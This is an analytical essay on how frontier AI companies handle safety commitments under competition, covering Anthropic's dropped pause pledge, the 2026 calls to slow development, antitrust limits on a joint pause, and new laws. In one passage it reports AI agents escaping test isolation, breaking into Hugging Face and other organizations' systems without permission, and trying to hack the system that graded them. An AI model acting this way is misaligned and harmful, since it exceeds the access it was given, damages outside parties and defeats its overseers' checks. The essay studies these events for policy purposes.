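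The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set looser terms than OpenAI had. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because, it argued, they would protect society only if all relevant developers used them. It added that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too, but unlike OpenAI, it listed no conditions.

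Each of these clauses is sensible on its own, because a safeguard at one company protects few people if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a competitor. The clauses become a problem when every company reasons this way at once.

Suppose five companies each regard a 5 percent increase in the world's total risk as too small to matter. One company relaxes its safeguards enough to raise the risk by 5 percent. The next measures its 5 percent from the new, higher total, and so on. Once all five have relaxed their safeguards, the risk is 28 percent higher. After three rounds of these increases, the risk has more than doubled.

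Safety standards can fall even if no company intends to lower them, because companies judge one another's safeguards from outside and make mistakes. If six companies all have safeguards rated 100, and each estimates its five rivals' ratings with a typical error of 10 points, the lowest of the five estimates will average about 88. A company that matches its lowest estimate will cut its own standard by about 12 points, although no rival has weakened anything. If the others do the same, the next round starts from the lower level.

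OpenAI's conditions would prevent much of this. Rigorous confirmation rules out cuts based on a misreading, and public notice allows others to object. Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer stops it from dropping to that developer's level. But the minimum still depends on the least careful company, so a careless newcomer can lower it for everyone.

In its appendix, Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguards, but only where the cost is comparable or lower. Cheap improvements should therefore spread through the industry, but a company that pays first for expensive ones, such as protection against theft by a state, has no assurance that the others will follow.

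The current policy does make it somewhat harder for standards to decline. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to encourage regulation. The company also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. These measures don't set a minimum standard, but they would make a decline visible.

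### How well companies kept the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. Outsiders could not tell whether such a company had good security anyway, and it may have, since firms have reasons to keep the details private.

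In Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. GovAI counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted frameworks by early 2026. However, when SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated twelve frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, they scored only 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent. The most common gaps included missing numerical limits on acceptable risk and missing capability thresholds at which development would pause.

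Companies thus kept the part of the Seoul promise that an outsider could quickly check by looking for a document, but largely neglected the part that would have constrained them. One of the two scores rates disclosed conduct and the other rates written policy, and neither involved going inside a company.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive confidential data and the right to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, and it illustrates the difficulty, described earlier, of checking a rival's conduct without revealing its progress. Competition gave Anthropic a reason to withhold the evidence that would have let its rivals and the public check its promise.

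### The argument over version 3.0

Critics mainly complain that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. One said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that he should hold the company to it. Others said people had chosen careers because of the promise. GovAI, which came to support much of the rewrite, agreed that Anthropic had given this impression and had not corrected it.

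Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, replied to the expected criticism on the day that version came out. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast".

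The text supports him on the narrow point, since it did contain an exit clause. But the clause was in a footnote, and the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency. Someone who joined the company or publicly defended it that year could fairly have concluded that ordinary competition would not release it from the promise. Critics also objected more generally that if a company's leaders can amend a promise whenever they think keeping it would be a mistake, the promise adds nothing to their judgment at the time.

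A safety promise that a company can amend still constrains it somewhat, because amending it is a burden too. Anthropic had to publish and explain its change, and it lost some trust. A company will keep a promise when doing so is less of a burden than changing it. Anthropic roughly followed this pattern. It kept the promise at ASL-3, where the burden was moderate, and gave it up before the levels at which the burden would have been very high.

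Defenders point to what the policy achieved in the meantime. It led Anthropic to develop filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies built similar filters. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is the main source for the claim that its policy caused all this, and the other companies faced pressure from governments too, but the order of events is consistent with that claim. GovAI worries, however, that companies which copied the original policy may now copy the retreat without adding the reports and goals that came with it.

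GovAI defends the rewrite by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would then have lost the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. GovAI prefers the last option, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

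Honesty is better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept, but the company had other options. GovAI suggests that it could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have depended on rivals. GovAI also thinks Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, since the company's own argument implies that only regulation can solve the problem. Anthropic also gave up a way to warn governments, because stopping work over a danger would have sent them a stronger signal than any risk report can.

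### How much of the change competition explains

Anthropic attributed its decision to competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. But it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, because it expected to face that choice. A player in a game with a known last round may likewise stop cooperating before the end.

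Without rivals, Anthropic would still have had ambiguous tests, been unable to protect its models from the most capable states, and lost revenue by pausing. But it could have waited for better tests and security without the risk of being overtaken. In Gan's model, which rests on assumed inputs, the fear of losing the prize was a racing lab's main reason to refuse a delay. A company in a race might therefore refuse a delay that it would accept if it had no rivals.

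Competition therefore probably explains most of the decision to drop the duty to pause, and some of the government inaction too, since politicians had put competitiveness first. It explains much less of the earlier loosening. The company seems to have lengthened the testing interval and narrowed the security standard because it found its first draft awkward to comply with, and it might have done the same without rivals.

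Outsiders also find it hard to separate a company's self-interest from competitive pressure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October prospectus, reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Automated research is thus both the most serious danger identified in its safety policy and the activity it expects its survival to depend on. A company in that position has a strong motive to find its safety thresholds ambiguous, whether or not they are.

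Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its duty to pause, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Competition did not determine everything the company did after it gave up that duty.

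## The attempts of 2026 to slow AI development together

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, partly because its rivals had made no matching promise. In September, the leaders of its main American rivals said publicly that they too wanted AI development to slow down. The companies have since taken several steps, most of them independently, but none of these steps limits how fast a rival may develop AI.

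### What changed over the summer

By June, Anthropic was warning about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The company thought AI had not reached that point but was speeding up AI research at an alarming rate, Felstead explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He cited METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can finish alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It saw little use in stopping alone, because that "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it wanted.

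In July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. The signers wrote that competition put pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone down at once. They did not ask for a slowdown, so signing the letter did not commit their employers to anything.

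John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game because each party's choice depends on what it thinks the others expect.

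Meanwhile, several companies' models had reached outside systems during tests. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

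On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry had to slow down because of the faster research and the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

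Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had asked for a six-month pause and attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he believed researchers could greatly reduce the danger with an extra year or two.

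His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government support where the law made cooperation difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, whatever its rivals did. Without outside evaluators, nobody could check whether a company was keeping to an agreed speed.

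Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs' endorsements came within nine hours. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, soon confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

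These endorsements were stronger evidence of a willingness to slow down than the answers at Davos in January, but the leaders gave up little by making them.

### What each company agreed to do

OpenAI had stopped some of its work before Amodei's essay appeared. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

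According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. The company also reviews a model before moving it from research to internal use, and again before releasing it. Like the biologists of 1974, OpenAI ended a short halt with new rules. But the biologists had a government agency write theirs, whereas OpenAI decided alone when to stop, when to resume and what to change.

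Anthropic's embedded evaluators have started work, but it is unclear how much they can restrain the company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers pay them more, they may not be independent.

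The nuclear industry dealt with the pay problem by matching salaries, and its inspectors had the support of a regulator that could close a plant. Anthropic's evaluators can report what they find, but no American regulator has comparable power over an AI company.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's new name for AI). Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems. Companies already followed several of these practices, and the accord creates no legal duties. In Gan's model, the accord does not change the speed of the race.

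Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. The same day, OpenAI announced products that would make AI more persistent and independent, but Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

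The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

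On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, Amodei explained in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

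Anthropic also began an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable ones.

| Step | Who agreed | To what | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October | OpenAI | Two temporary halts to parts of its frontier work | OpenAI | Reputation (both halts are over) |
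| Embedded evaluators, from September | Anthropic | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | The evaluators, with Anthropic's permission | Reputation |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors that the companies appoint | No penalty |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate", and alerts about incidents | Outside testers in some cases | Reputation |
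| Training delay and waiting period, 30 November | Anthropic | At least six weeks' delay, and 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research | Anthropic, with evaluators inside the company | Reputation, and possibly shareholder lawsuits if it misled investors |

Only the accord and the Paris Call bind several rivals, and their requirements are the least demanding. OpenAI and Anthropic took the more demanding steps separately, and each company can reverse its own.

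### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

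The estimated delay in capability is only about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks because Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January can begin from a better position than one in November would have.

If this is right, Anthropic also gave up less than Amodei suggested. It may lose six weeks of sales from its next model, but only a few days of its lead in research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which could set its research back more than the delay does. The delay may still be worthwhile. Nobody can steal a model's weights before training produces them, so better security helps most if it is ready by then.

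The 14-day wait could slow research more than the one-time, six-week delay to pretraining, because the wait recurs with every model that helps build the next. Lifland predicts that applying the wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the two milestones by about 2 months and by 3.5 to 5 months. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

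### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but agreeing with its rivals to do so may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms, but treat some kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Agreements to restrict output are usually illegal per se, and companies that jointly stopped developing and releasing products would, in form, be restricting output.

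Safety might not be a good defense even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a case in which an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the disaster they fear would mostly harm people outside the market.

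The legal risk also depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer would pause if its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others would pause similar work until someone fixed the problem. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement to condemn. A signed pact would carry the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

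Companies therefore have to choose between a pause that is legally safe and one that is likely to last. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties would help a pause last, as they did for many cartels, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had colluded.

Four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they describe the companies' agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint treats the essay as an offer and a rival's response as acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.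 They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

Public promises can help rivals trust one another in an assurance game, but this lawsuit gives them a reason to say less. The law can also turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game at the start, each party gets 3 if both keep the agreement and 2 if it alone breaks it. If each expects a legal cost of more than 1 when both keep it, breaking it becomes the better choice. That cost could be large, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

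By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates that the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already given his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought an exemption and new regulations together, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

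Competition lawyers have suggested a more modest solution. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many favored government guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge their plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

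The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead thinks a law would be the cleanest solution, because a company that stops because the law requires it is not colluding.

### How promises become law

American states have turned some of the companies' existing promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. It may still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

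New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for such companies. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company of that size takes in more than $1 million a day.

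The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Three percent is about 11 days' revenue, so the maximum fine grows with the company's sales, unlike the fixed fines in California and New York.

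The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over the agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing.

None of these laws sets a limit on speed, but Amodei wants a federal law that would. In June, he had already called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation:

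| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outside organizations |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, which an agency could extend |
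| Pacing | No training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match |

He also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal work that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that complied with the federal law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

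Lifland supports the assessments, tests and evaluators, but instead of a rule based on capability and safety, he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes about whether a model is safe. The argument over Anthropic's research threshold illustrates his concern, because the company and its evaluators could not easily tell whether progress had doubled. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap would treat careful and careless companies alike.

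### Whether leading by example raises standards

Anthropic already practices small versions of several rules it wants for everyone. Amodei still hopes for the "race to the top" that Anthropic's 2023 policy was meant to start. He says many people join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

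Outside evaluation offers some support for his argument. Less than three weeks after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, five other companies endorsed outside audits in the White House accord. But the summer's incidents had put every signer under pressure to act, and the accord doesn't require employee-like access, which suggests that a weaker version of a practice may spread more easily than the original.

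Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race toward safer practices and a race toward superintelligence. Since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence is worth the extra speed, especially as he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low.

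They disagree about which of two effects is larger, and nobody has measured either. If Anthropic's example cut the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 16 percent, but the faster race then raised it by a quarter, the chance would return to 20 percent. Amodei's stories about recruits are evidence only for the effect of the example. A required waiting period could preserve the example while reducing the effect on the race, because it would slow a leader that advances the frontier.

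### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when he made them. Anthropic would also be free to revise them if they got in its way. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

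Whether a rule protects established companies depends partly on its design. Suppose evaluators and audits cost every company $25 million a year. That is 5 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but only 0.1 percent for one with $25 billion. Such a rule could deter new competitors even if it also made AI safer. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leader while others catch up. A company interested only in keeping its lead would be unlikely to propose it.

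An exemption that let the four largest labs set their own pace would be the most useful to them and the hardest for outsiders to judge. The labs could save money by competing less and describe the result as caution. If a public agency set the limit, the labs would not need to negotiate it among themselves, though they could still lobby for one that suited them.

### Rivals in China

If companies in democratic countries all slowed down, they could lose their lead to China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

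The lead limits how much time Americans can gain by slowing down alone. Suppose they are nine months ahead and halve their speed while China does not slow down. China catches up after 18 months, when American AI is nine months behind where it would otherwise have been. Slowing by a different amount would change when China catches up, but the delay would still be nine months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which is longer than the lead he describes, so the United States would have to widen its lead or China would have to slow down too.

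Amodei proposes combining pacing with limits on exports to China and talks on safety. He still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If Chinese developers learn from American models and papers, a slowdown may also shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay, because those developers would have less to copy.

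Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than any American lead could provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Such a pause tests whether the countries are in an assurance game, but if they are not, the country that pauses loses part of its lead.

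Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the July letter, wrote that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. The White House has taken steps toward a hotline on which the United States and China could report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it would not let either country check how fast the other was developing AI.
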